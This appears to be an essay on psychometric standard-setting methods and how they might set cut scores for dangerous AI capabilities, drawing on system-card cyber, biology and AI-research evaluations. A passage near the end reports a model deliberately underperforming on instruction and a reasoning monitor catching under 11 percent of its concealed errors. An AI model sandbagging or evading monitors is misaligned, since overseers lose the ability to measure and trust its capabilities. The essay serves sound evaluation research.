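Such interviews are valuable because most other studies rely on questionnaires, which show whether panelists liked the task but not how they did it. Comparing the settings is also useful because online workshops are cheaper and can recruit from several continents. But both settings used item-descriptor matching, so the comparison can't show whether another method would have produced different cut scores.

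### Claims that still need a test

Ferrara and colleagues argued that matching suits subject experts better than judging probabilities does, but they presented this as a set of hypotheses and called for studies of it. Panelists' comments are consistent with the argument, but Mapmark and Angoff panelists have also given their methods good ratings. A proper test would compare how accurately similar panelists perform the two tasks.

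None of the later studies described here tests the claim that the cut scores resist shifts in the estimated difficulty of items. An item from outside the threshold region can move the cut score even when the cut score is the region's midpoint.

In Ferrara and colleagues' 46-page example, the region between Basic and Proficient runs from 504 to 505, with a midpoint of 504.5. Suppose one of the clearly Proficient items at 507 turns out to be easier and moves to 500. It now sits among the Basic items, so the region starts at 500 and the midpoint falls to 502.5. A Bookmark cut score based on the item at 504 would not have moved. The example doesn't show how often this happens on real tests, but the German panel's trouble with its two easiest items suggests that a few oddly placed items can move the midpoint a lot.

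The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study seems to have directly compared item-descriptor matching with the Bookmark method or Mapmark, using separate panels but the same items and descriptors. Haschke and colleagues recommended running the Angoff or Bookmark method alongside matching in a future study of adults' scientific literacy.

The Mapmark pilot shows why such a study matters. Groups using the same method agreed closely, but the Proficient cut scores from Mapmark and the Angoff method were 20 points apart. Close agreement within a matching panel could not reveal a gap like that. Ferrara and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Bookmark method may give lower cut scores than other methods. It is unknown whether item-descriptor matching does too.

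## Can tasks be matched to levels when they are written?

An item-descriptor matching panel receives a finished test and decides which level each item fits. Item writers could instead decide this in advance by choosing a level descriptor and writing an item that requires what it describes. Lewis and Cook (2020) build a method on this idea in *Embedded Standard Setting*. They treat writing the descriptors and writing items to match them as the main work of standard setting, and use test data to find the cut scores. They argue that if the items turn out about as hard as their levels suggest, the usual workshop becomes unnecessary or much smaller. Lewis had earlier helped develop the Bookmark method, which helped make such workshops popular.

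Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025) make the wider case for planning tests this way in their handbook chapter, *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*. They complain that one team usually writes the items and another analyses the results, with little contact between them. It is then partly luck whether the test measures precisely near a cut score or has items that require what a descriptor mentions. They want the descriptors to guide item writers at the start and to explain scores at the end. Earlier planning could prevent problems like the one Cognia had with its lowest cut score, where the test had no items written for Level 1.

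### Where targets and difficulty disagree least

In embedded standard setting, writers aim each item at a particular level, called its target level. Once people have taken the test, each item also has a location on the scale. If the writers aimed perfectly, every item for one level would be easier than every item for the next, and the cut score would go in the gap between the two groups. On a real test the groups overlap, so Lewis and Cook estimate the cut score by optimising the relationship between the items' target levels and how the items group in the data.

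The choice of how to measure a cut score's fit to the targets can matter. Ferrara and colleagues' invented 46-page example can illustrate this, although its levels are a panelist's matches, not writers' targets, and the calculation below is not a published result. The table covers the pages where Below Basic and Basic items are mixed. All items before page 8 are Below Basic, and those on pages 16 to 19 are Basic.

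| Page | Level | Location | Misplaced items if the cut comes after this page | Total distance if the cut is at this location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Below Basic | 490 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | Basic | 492 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | Below Basic | 496 | 3 | 10 |
| 11 | Basic | 497 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 | Basic | 497 | 5 | 9 |
| 13 | Below Basic | 499 | 4 | 11 |
| 14 | Below Basic | 499 | 3 | 11 |
| 15 | Basic | 500 | 4 | 14 |

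The simplest measure counts the items on the wrong side of the cut. A cut after page 8, 10 or 14 misplaces three items, so the count gives no reason to prefer one of these positions. After page 8, the misplaced items are all Below Basic items above the cut. After page 10, there are some Below Basic items above it and some Basic items below it, and after page 14, they are all Basic items below it. Setting the cut score midway between the neighbouring items would give 491, 496.5 and 499.5 respectively.

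Another measure adds up how far each misplaced item is from the cut. For a cut score c and item locations x, the total is

D(c) = sum of (c − x) for Basic items below c + sum of (x − c) for Below Basic items above c

With a cut score of 497, the Basic item on page 9 is 5 points too low, and the Below Basic items on pages 13 and 14 are each 2 points too high. These errors add up to 9 points, and no other cut score gives a lower total. Logistic regression on the same matches gives a similar cut score of 495.3.

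Adding distances breaks the tie by giving more weight to items that are far from where they should be. That makes sense if a large miss is stronger evidence about the boundary than a small one, but a large miss may only mean that someone labelled the item badly. If reviewers relabelled the item on page 9 as Below Basic, the lowest total would fall from 9 to 4, and every cut score from 497 to 499 would achieve it instead of only one.

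As in item-descriptor matching, both measures also depend on the response probability (RP) that analysts used to locate the items.

### What a mismatch can reveal

An item can miss its target level because the writer misjudged what it demands, the descriptor is vague, or something incidental affects its difficulty. Matches switch back and forth in a threshold region for much the same reasons. Each cause needs a different remedy, and difficulty figures can't show which cause applies, so someone who knows the subject has to read the item.

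Alt ELPA, a test for English learners with the most significant cognitive disabilities, included a review of this kind. Nine US states gave the test in 2023–24. According to Cambium Assessment's *Alternate English Language Proficiency Assessment for the 21st Century* (2025), writers aimed each item at a particular descriptor from the start. Educators evaluated these targets in summer 2022 when they reviewed the items for content and bias. In summer 2023, educators held a workshop on the items whose data did not match their targets, and confirmed over 80 percent of the target levels.

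This suggests that the educators did not simply relabel items to fit the data. But pupils still found each confirmed item easier or harder than its target level implies. If the target is right, either the descriptor or something incidental in the item must explain the mismatch.

### Vague descriptors

The descriptor was often the problem in an evaluation of NAEP's 1992 mathematics levels by CRESST, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions*, Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995) split the descriptors into statements of separate skills, such as "estimating with whole numbers", with 18 statements for grade 4, 31 for grade 8 and 35 for grade 12.

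Six mathematics educators for each grade then went through about 200 items and ticked every statement that described what an item required. They worked independently and took seven hours on average. The researchers grouped the statements by content and did not tell the educators that the statements came from different levels, so the educators could not use the level to guess how hard an item ought to be.

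The table shows how many items were left without any matching statement, depending on how many judges had to agree.

| Judges who had to agree | Grade 4 (178 items) | Grade 8 (211 items) | Grade 12 (208 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 132 (74%) | 116 (55%) | 177 (85%) |
| At least five | 81 (46%) | 30 (14%) | 120 (58%) |
| At least four | 28 (16%) | 2 (1%) | 34 (16%) |

Sugrue and colleagues chose the four-judge rule because stricter ones left too few items to analyse. It is fairly lenient, since four judges might agree by chance on at least one of the many statements for each item.

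The judges disagreed most about statements that did not mention specific mathematical content. One grade 4 statement concerned problem-solving strategies "such as identifying and using appropriate information". At least four judges matched it to 70 items, but they split three against three on another 62. The judges also had trouble with similar wording at different levels. The Basic descriptor for grade 4 mentioned simple real-world problems. The Proficient one mentioned real-world problems without the word "simple", and the researchers labelled these "routine" for the exercise. One judge said it "drove me wild" trying to tell "simple" from "routine".

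As a result, 185 of the 211 grade 8 items matched statements from at least two levels, and 58 matched statements from all three. Assigning each item to the highest level it matched gave 13 Basic items, 121 Proficient and 75 Advanced. Assigning it to the level with the most matching statements, and counting tied items once at each tied level, gave 159 Basic, 74 Proficient and 21 Advanced. The choice of rule changed the levels of the items themselves, whereas in Kaftandjieva's study it changed the cut scores.

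In embedded standard setting, a writer normally records a single target level for each item. An item that fits Basic and Proficient equally well therefore appears to target one level as clearly as any other item, and people may not notice the overlap until the data arrive.

Sugrue and colleagues also checked whether pupils' results fitted the descriptors. Their standard was that, on the typical item matched to a statement, at least 65 percent of pupils at the statement's level and fewer than half of those one level below answered correctly. Only 17 of the 39 statements with enough items met this standard, even though they sometimes relaxed the second condition slightly.

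Some statements were in the wrong order of difficulty. One Advanced statement for grade 8 described using number sense to judge whether an answer is reasonable, and 72 percent of Basic pupils answered the typical matching item correctly. For a Basic statement about using fundamental algebraic concepts, 37 percent did. If writers had written items to match these two statements, the Basic items would mostly have been harder than the Advanced ones, and no cut score could have separated them in the intended order.

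NAEP's writers worked from a content framework and did not aim their items at these descriptors, so the study does not directly test embedded standard setting. Some variation among items matched to the same statement is also normal, as in Mapmark's domains. Sugrue and colleagues concluded that linking the levels to test design from the start might be the only way to find out whether valid descriptions were possible. This would probably have improved coverage, since more than half of the statements for grades 8 and 12 matched fewer than nine items. But it would not have helped a writer tell a simple problem from a routine one.

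Descriptors can also change after the cut scores are set. The State of Maine's *Maine Through Year Assessment Scoring and Reporting FAQ* (2025) explains that the state used embedded standard setting in July 2023. In summer 2025, after feedback from a federal review, the state reworded some descriptors for clarity. Rewording may not change what a level requires, but if it does, some items no longer fit their target levels and the cut score needs to be reviewed.

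### Agreement that the writers create

The best evidence that writers can write items to a target level comes from Alt ELPA. Kim and Cai (2025), in *Embedding Embedded Standard Setting*, found that the writers' target levels predicted the items' difficulty well. Earlier work measured this relationship with a correlation, which also depends on how many levels there are and how the items are spread among them. Kim and Cai instead used a regression, which estimates how difficulty changes from one target level to the next, and built it into the model that estimates the difficulties.

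The result is encouraging, given how poorly teachers predict borderline pupils' success rates. Writing an item for a level may be easier than predicting what percentage of pupils will answer it correctly, because the writer only has to get the items roughly in order.

Item writers know which level they are aiming at and that items for higher levels are supposed to be harder. A writer can make a Proficient item harder with a longer text or more awkward numbers, neither of which the descriptor mentions. The item's difficulty will then match its target level, and the developer may present this as evidence that the cut score reflects the descriptor. This seems to me the main weakness of the method, although the agreement is not entirely circular, because writers don't control how pupils answer. The same problem could arise with AI tasks that their authors label by level.

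Even genuine agreement between the target levels and the data shows only that the levels are in the right order. Suppose two teams write items from the same descriptors, and the second team's items are all ten points easier. Both sets of targets could match the data perfectly, but the second team's cut score would be ten points lower. The descriptors would have to be very precise to rule this out. Agreement could therefore hide a gap like the one between the Mapmark and Angoff panels.

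Revising the targets after seeing the data makes the problem worse. In the worked example, relabelling page 9 more than halved the total disagreement without changing the test or anyone's answers. Developers should therefore record the original targets and report how well those agreed with the data before relabelling or removing any items.

Kim and Cai's model raises a subtler version of this concern. It uses the target levels to help estimate item difficulties, so when few pupils have answered an item, its estimated difficulty may move towards those of other items at the same level. This makes the estimates more stable, which is useful for a test with few pupils, but it could make the targets look more accurate than they are. The effect was probably small here, because the estimates were nearly identical to those from a standard model. CRESST, which published the study, had also helped to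 develop Alt ELPA, so an independent check would be useful.

One way to meet the objection is to repeat the blind matching that Sugrue and colleagues used. Educators who don't know the target levels could match a sample of the items to the descriptors. If a writer had made a Basic skill look Proficient by adding awkward numbers, the educators might notice. The Alt ELPA educators had an easier task, because they evaluated levels that the writers had already proposed. Likewise, panelists who knew ACT's choices found its mathematics domains more convincing than did people who sorted the items without knowing those choices.

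Blind matching still can't show whether the writers as a group aimed too high or too low. Checking that would require a separate panel to set cut scores on the same test by another method. *A Comparison of Combined Scoring and Standard-setting approaches*, a conference paper from April 2026, sets out to compare embedded standard setting with a variation of the Bookmark method, and describes the embedded method as "not yet well represented in the literature". It judges the methods by how well results on a test given during the school year predict performance on the state's own test. That is a useful outside check, but the state's levels also depend on cut scores, and a method could predict those levels well even if the state's cut scores were in the wrong place.

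## What would a panel have to work with in a dangerous-capability task suite?

ACT could give its NAEP panel an ordered item booklet, a descriptor for each level and results from thousands of pupils. A panel setting a cut score for an AI model's dangerous capabilities would have to start from the tasks that developers and government institutes use now. Developers describe many of these tasks in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three kinds of capability: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which means doing research that leads to better AI models.

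### Cyber tasks

In most of OpenAI's automated cyber tests, a model gets flawed software and has to break in. In SRE-Bench, it has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Suite | Tasks | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
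|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | 262 | Meeting all six objectives, best of four attempts | 69% | 99% |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | Solving the challenge | 34 tasks (15%) | 86 tasks (38%) |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Recovering a protected code | 1 task | 10 tasks |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 | Solving the challenge at least once | 6 tasks | 9 tasks |

Other suites differ in how they treat partial success. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws and checks for 16 signs of progress on each, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. A panel could give each sign its own page in the booklet, as Bookmark panels do with each score point of a written answer. ExploitGym has 869 flaws and gives no credit for partial progress, so a very similar task from that suite would get only one page.

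Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so its results can't show which tasks are harder. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw described, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company responded by building a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score on the new version as 39 percent. The two scores may not use the same measure, but the gap suggests that a task's difficulty can depend heavily on what a model has already seen.

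The suites are also less varied than their task counts suggest. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in the same piece of browser software, and the 262 SRE-Bench tasks come from 19 programs. A panelist who has studied several tasks from one program may learn little from another task from the same program.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on both short tasks and simulated networks. Digital Today reports AISI's April 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved an average of 71.4 percent of the hardest short tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 68.6 percent. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

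The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, require a sequence of attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an industrial control range in 3 of 10.

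Treating the steps of a range as separate items would be misleading. If an attack stops at step 16, the model never tries the later steps, so the result doesn't show how hard they are. AISI also notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts, so even a complete attack is limited evidence that the model could attack a well-defended network.

### Biology tasks and their human baselines

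OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge to help decide whether a model has reached its High level in biology. These are the nearest equivalent to a school test, because their questions have agreed answers and most of the tests come with scores from human experts.

| Test | Questions | Experts tested | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
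|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

In the virology test, a model must select every true statement from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. The tacit-knowledge test is ordinary multiple choice, and the two protocol tests require short written answers.

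For three of the tests, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. With 12 experts, that is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could noticeably change the threshold. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI instead used the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's, so this threshold may be stricter.

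Refusals complicate the scores because OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's 63 percent is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raises the score to 90 percent, and excluding them would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra's original score is below the 80 percent threshold, but both adjusted scores are above it.

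The biosecurity organisation SecureBio excludes refusals. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newer model scored about 61 percent on the same virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. It also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge, so a panel could not assume that a newer model is better at every kind of task.

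OpenAI tested Astra for the higher level, Critical, with four prediction tasks. The model receives some biological data and predicts laboratory results it hasn't seen, and most of the data are unpublished. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. On one task, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the real results, against a threshold of 0.60. Each task contains many predictions but produces one overall score, so a panel would have four large items to judge instead of a long booklet.

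OpenAI has already added further tests for GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model estimates how likely 21 unpublished experiments are to support their hypotheses. Another grades the accuracy and novelty of a new computational method. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests used to assess a capability level from "additional informational assessments". A panel would need to know which group a task belongs to before letting it affect the cut score.

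### AI research tasks

The AI research suite mixes ordinary items with open-ended projects. One test contains 41 real bugs that came from OpenAI's experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

Other tasks measure how much a model improves something. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 percent would mean training in zero time, which is impossible. The best human solution scores 72 percent. Another test has 12 pairings of a model with a benchmark to improve it on, and a third has 72 machine-learning competitions scored by percentile against a reference set of solutions.

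A scoring guide lists what a written answer needs to earn each point, but a speedup in a training run isn't divided into points. The panel would have to decide which improvements get their own pages in the booklet, and that decision could affect the cut score.

### What the thresholds describe

The level descriptors would be harder to use than NAEP's. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

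A task can show that a model found a new flaw and used it. But the threshold also uses the words "many" and "critical", which refer to systems across the world, and "hardened", which can mean different things to different testers. Irregular saw Astra exploit new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed, so these findings may be compatible. A panel would need an agreed definition of "hardened" before deciding whether a model had met the threshold.

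In biology, the wording of the High threshold is further from the tasks. It concerns "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats", which is about what another person could do with the model's help, whereas the tests measure what the model knows. OpenAI connects the two by assuming that practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles.

That assumption is reasonable but leaves a large gap, because a model could beat most experts at troubleshooting and still give advice that a novice cannot follow. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies of how much models help people could change its conclusion. It also says that some of its Critical tasks are not directly relevant to a threat. Safer substitutes are sensible, but they make the link to the threshold less direct.

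NAEP's descriptor for a Basic fourth-grade reader mentions simple inferences, and a panelist can read an item and see whether it requires one. Panelists couldn't judge this way whether a question about a failed experiment requires the ability to help a novice cause severe harm, so someone would first have to write descriptors of the skills that ability depends on.

### How developers decide that a threshold has been reached

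OpenAI based Astra's cyber rating on a general judgment about several kinds of evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Much of the new evidence came from long tests in which experts watched the model but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Within 12 hours, it also gained more control of a hardened operating system than it should have had. OpenAI weighed these results together with the automated tests and did not specify a benchmark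 score that would have been enough on its own.

OpenAI's biology decision used numbers more directly. Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution. It was below the threshold on every current Critical test, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. Each test had a numerical threshold, but people still had to decide how to classify a model that was above three of the four High thresholds.

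The closest thing to a standard-setting panel is OpenAI's survey of 14 outside experts, which informed the thresholds for three of the four Critical tests. OpenAI had surveyed 20 experts for two older tests. It combined the survey results with internal discussion and calls the current thresholds preliminary. It does not report the question it asked, how much the experts disagreed or how it turned their answers into a number, all of which ACT published for Mapmark.

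Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's more capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. These comparisons can save work when a new model is clearly weaker, but they depend on the earlier judgment being right. They also don't help with a model that is more capable than all the others, which is when a threshold decision matters most.

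Outsiders can find these judgments hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the newer models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident that they don't. A documented cut score would show which assumptions he and OpenAI disagreed about, though it would not remove that doubt.

### What the panel would lose

A school testing programme can estimate how hard its items are because many people of different abilities answer them. Even the short German adult science test had results from thousands. By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research with more than 30 AI systems. Some models are also closely related. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

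With so few test-takers, the panel lacks most of the information it needs to order its booklet. Suppose that Astra solved all six CyScenarioBench tasks that Sol solved, plus three more. The booklet could then have only three groups: six easier tasks, three harder ones and one that neither model solved. The results would not show how to order the tasks within a group or how far apart to place the groups on a Mapmark item map. Results from more models and a statistical scale could help.

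The panel would also lack useful impact data. The percentage of 30 AI systems that score above a cut mostly depends on which systems AISI chose to test, so it gives little reason to move the cut.

Repeated attempts also change what counts as success. On a school test, a response probability of 0.67 refers to a single attempt at an item, but an AI model can try the same task many times, and testers often report its best result. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in five has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The same task could therefore count as mastered over five attempts but far from mastered on one. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but panelists need to know whether they are judging the chance of success on one attempt or over several.

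Tasks scored in different ways lack a common unit. On NAEP, an extra point on one item counts the same as an extra point on another. In a dangerous-capability suite, it isn't clear how many correct virology answers should equal one completed cyber range, or a higher correlation on a prediction task. Each subject could have its own cut score, but the problem would remain within biology and AI research, where developers use several kinds of scoring for one threshold.

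NAEP also has a framework that sets out what its items should cover. Different organisations wrote the AI suites for different purposes, so a panel would receive no shared list of skills. The panel would have to build one before it could group tasks into domains or match them to levels.

The tasks also quickly become too easy. OpenAI has retired its earlier High tests in cybersecurity because models had mastered them, and is considering retiring two of the four High tests in biology. It dropped an older Critical biology test partly because a label in the test environment revealed how many answers were correct. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

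Most of NAEP's 1992 cut scores stayed in use for decades, but a panel's cut score for AI capabilities might not outlast the next model. In September 2026 Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that its successor reached that level in November. A four-day panel meeting would fit between the two releases, but field trials like those ACT ran beforehand probably would not. If developers then replaced most of the tasks, the panel would also lack the repeated items that could link its old cut score to the new test.

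Even a current score might not show what a model can do. NAEP panelists had to allow for pupils who didn't try hard, but an AI model might deliberately do badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. A panel could not assume that a wrong answer meant a missing skill, although these results don't show that Astra underperforms without instructions.

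Panelists would have trouble studying the tasks. Mapmark's long review allowed roughly five minutes an item, which is not enough for a task that takes an expert 12 hours. Developers also withhold details of some tasks because publishing them could help attackers, so only vetted specialists could read the full booklet. This would exclude most of the general public, which was represented on the Mapmark panel.

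## What would Mapmark need to set a cut score for AI?

A Mapmark panel for AI would need a single scale for both models and tasks, tasks grouped into domains by skill, and a prediction of how well a model at each point on the scale would do in each domain. ACT could work these out from a finished test taken by thousands of pupils. Researchers have built parts of this for AI models, though mostly to track progress.

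### Adapting the procedure

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to start, because many of its tasks end in clear success or failure. The organisers would run as many models as they could on every task, with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. They would need old and weak models as well as new ones. If every model solves a task, the results show only that it is easy, and its estimated difficulty can keep falling without worsening the fit. Likewise, if no model solves a task, its estimated difficulty can keep rising.

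Analysts would then place each task on an item map, at the point where a model has, say, a two-in-three chance of success on one attempt. Each column would represent a kind of skill, such as finding flaws, building exploits or moving through a network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that an attacker must both find a flaw and build an exploit that uses it. The roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that it gathers mostly measure exploit building. A panelist looking at a "cyber" column filled from these benchmarks would learn little about whether a model can find flaws.

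Each column would need domains that differ in difficulty. The column for building attacks, for example, might have one domain for attacks on software without modern protections and another for attacks on software that has them. This division makes sense in terms of content, and the second domain would probably be harder. Experts who had not seen the organisers' choices should then sort the tasks into the domains, as people did for ACT's mathematics domains.

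*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty measures well over a narrow range, while one with a wide spread of difficulty has few questions at any level and gives noisier results. This trade-off affects how many tasks each domain needs. A panel wants many tasks near the cut score, but nobody knows where that is before Round 1. The organisers could start with a wide spread and add tasks around the Round 1 cut scores, but this would make the process longer.

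Panelists would otherwise follow much the same steps as the NAEP panel. Before the final round, they could see which known models fall above and below each cut score, which would be more useful than seeing a percentage of models. They should not see these names earlier, because a cut score just below a product already on sale could be expensive for its developer.

### The scales that exist

Epoch AI publishes a chart that closely resembles Mapmark's domain score chart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's benchmark results into one number, and the chart shows the score that a model with any given index value should get on each benchmark. The calculation uses the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a "slope" in place of the item's discrimination. Epoch sets the units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To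 explain the slope, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A panelist choosing between cut scores of 140 and 150 would learn more from ARC-AGI, where the expected score rises by 47 percentage points over that range, than from WeirdML, where it rises by 20.

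The two benchmarks share a location only at a response probability of 0.50. At 0.67, the usual formula puts WeirdML at about 154.3 and ARC-AGI at 148.8. That 5.5-point gap is substantial because, when Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, which METR, another research group, measures in human working time. The response probability would therefore still affect an AI panel's item map and first bookmarks.

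The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped write. Epoch AI used 41 benchmarks in one version of the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. To enter the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent. Epoch AI reports a 90 percent interval for each model's position, except for the two models that fix the scale. It says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes testing leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. A Mapmark panel would need results from those smaller models to locate the easier tasks on the scale.

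Anthropic has made its own version of Epoch AI's scores. According to the web notes headed *Epoch AI*, it uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's. To share a cut score, two developers would both need to run a common set of tasks.

Epoch's index could supply a chart for Round 2 but not an ordered item booklet for Round 1, because a benchmark average doesn't show which tasks a model solved. Epoch also needs scores from 0 to 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that only rank models against one another. A panel that used tasks such as speeding up a training run would have to decide how much improvement earns full marks.

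Researchers have fitted item response models to individual questions too. One collection holds the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 items from 27 datasets, and its developers used an item response model that allows for several abilities. However, 65 is still a small number of test-takers. If half of 65 independent test-takers solve an item, the standard error of that share is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 1 for 2,000 pupils. Related AI models provide even less information than independent test-takers would. Running each AI model again measures it more precisely but does not add another test-taker.

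Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index had almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 for the cyber version. A panel can use the domain indices to see which models are unusually strong in a domain. But Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than mathematical ability. A cut score of 160 also wouldn't represent the same degree of danger in each domain.

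METR's scale partly avoids the shortage of test-takers because it places tasks by how long people take to complete them. METR relates a model's successes to these times and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. AISI uses the same kind of scale for cyber tasks. Organisers could place a new task on such a scale before any model had tried it, and panelists would find "four hours of expert work" easier to interpret than an index value of 155. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for a model if one is routine and the other needs an unusual idea. A panel would still need domains to separate such tasks.

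### Distances and moving scales

Mapmark's item map adds distances between items to the booklet's page order, so panelists would need to know what a distance on an AI scale means. Epoch says that, in theory, a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. If so, a panelist could mistake a wide gap between items on the map for a large step in ability.

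This objection is weaker against the domain chart. Stretching one part of the scale would change the numbers beside the rows but not the expected domain scores of a model in a given row. Panelists could therefore judge a move from one row to another by how those scores change.

A scale that changes after the meeting is harder to deal with. Epoch refits its whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if its own results have not changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives it 166. Whatever the cause of the difference, the model would fall below a cut score of 165 on the first value and above it on the second. An AI panel would need a frozen version of the scale and some secret tasks that stayed in later versions, so that analysts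 could carry the cut score forward.

### An uneven model

Even a stable scale can mislead if a model's abilities don't follow the usual pattern. Suppose a suite has three equally weighted domains, and the chart predicts scores of 85, 60 and 25 percent in them at a scale value of 50. For the chart's other rows, assume that each ten-point increase on the scale multiplies the odds of success in every domain by about 2.7.

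| Scale value | Easy domain | Middle domain | Hard domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68% | 36% | 11% | 38% |
| 50 | 85% | 60% | 25% | 56.7% |
| 60 | 94% | 80% | 48% | 74% |
| 65 | 96% | 87% | 60% | 81% |
| A new model | 60% | 50% | 60% | 56.7% |

The new model has the same average as the row for 50, so the statistical model will place it at exactly 50 if all tasks discriminate equally. But the new model scores 25 percentage points below the prediction in the easy domain, 10 below in the middle domain and 35 above in the hard domain. A model with the usual pattern would have to reach 65 to do as well on the hard tasks.

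Suppose the panel set its cut score at 60 because it thought a model that could solve about half of the hard tasks needed stronger safeguards. The new model solves 60 percent of the hard tasks but scores only 50. Lowering the cut score to 50 would flag it, but would also flag ordinary models that solve only a quarter of the hard tasks.

Setting a separate cut score for each domain would expose the problem. The row for 60 gives cut scores of 94, 80 and 48 percent, and the new model would pass only the last. The panel would then need a rule for combining the results. The new model would require safeguards if passing one domain were enough, but not if it had to pass all three.

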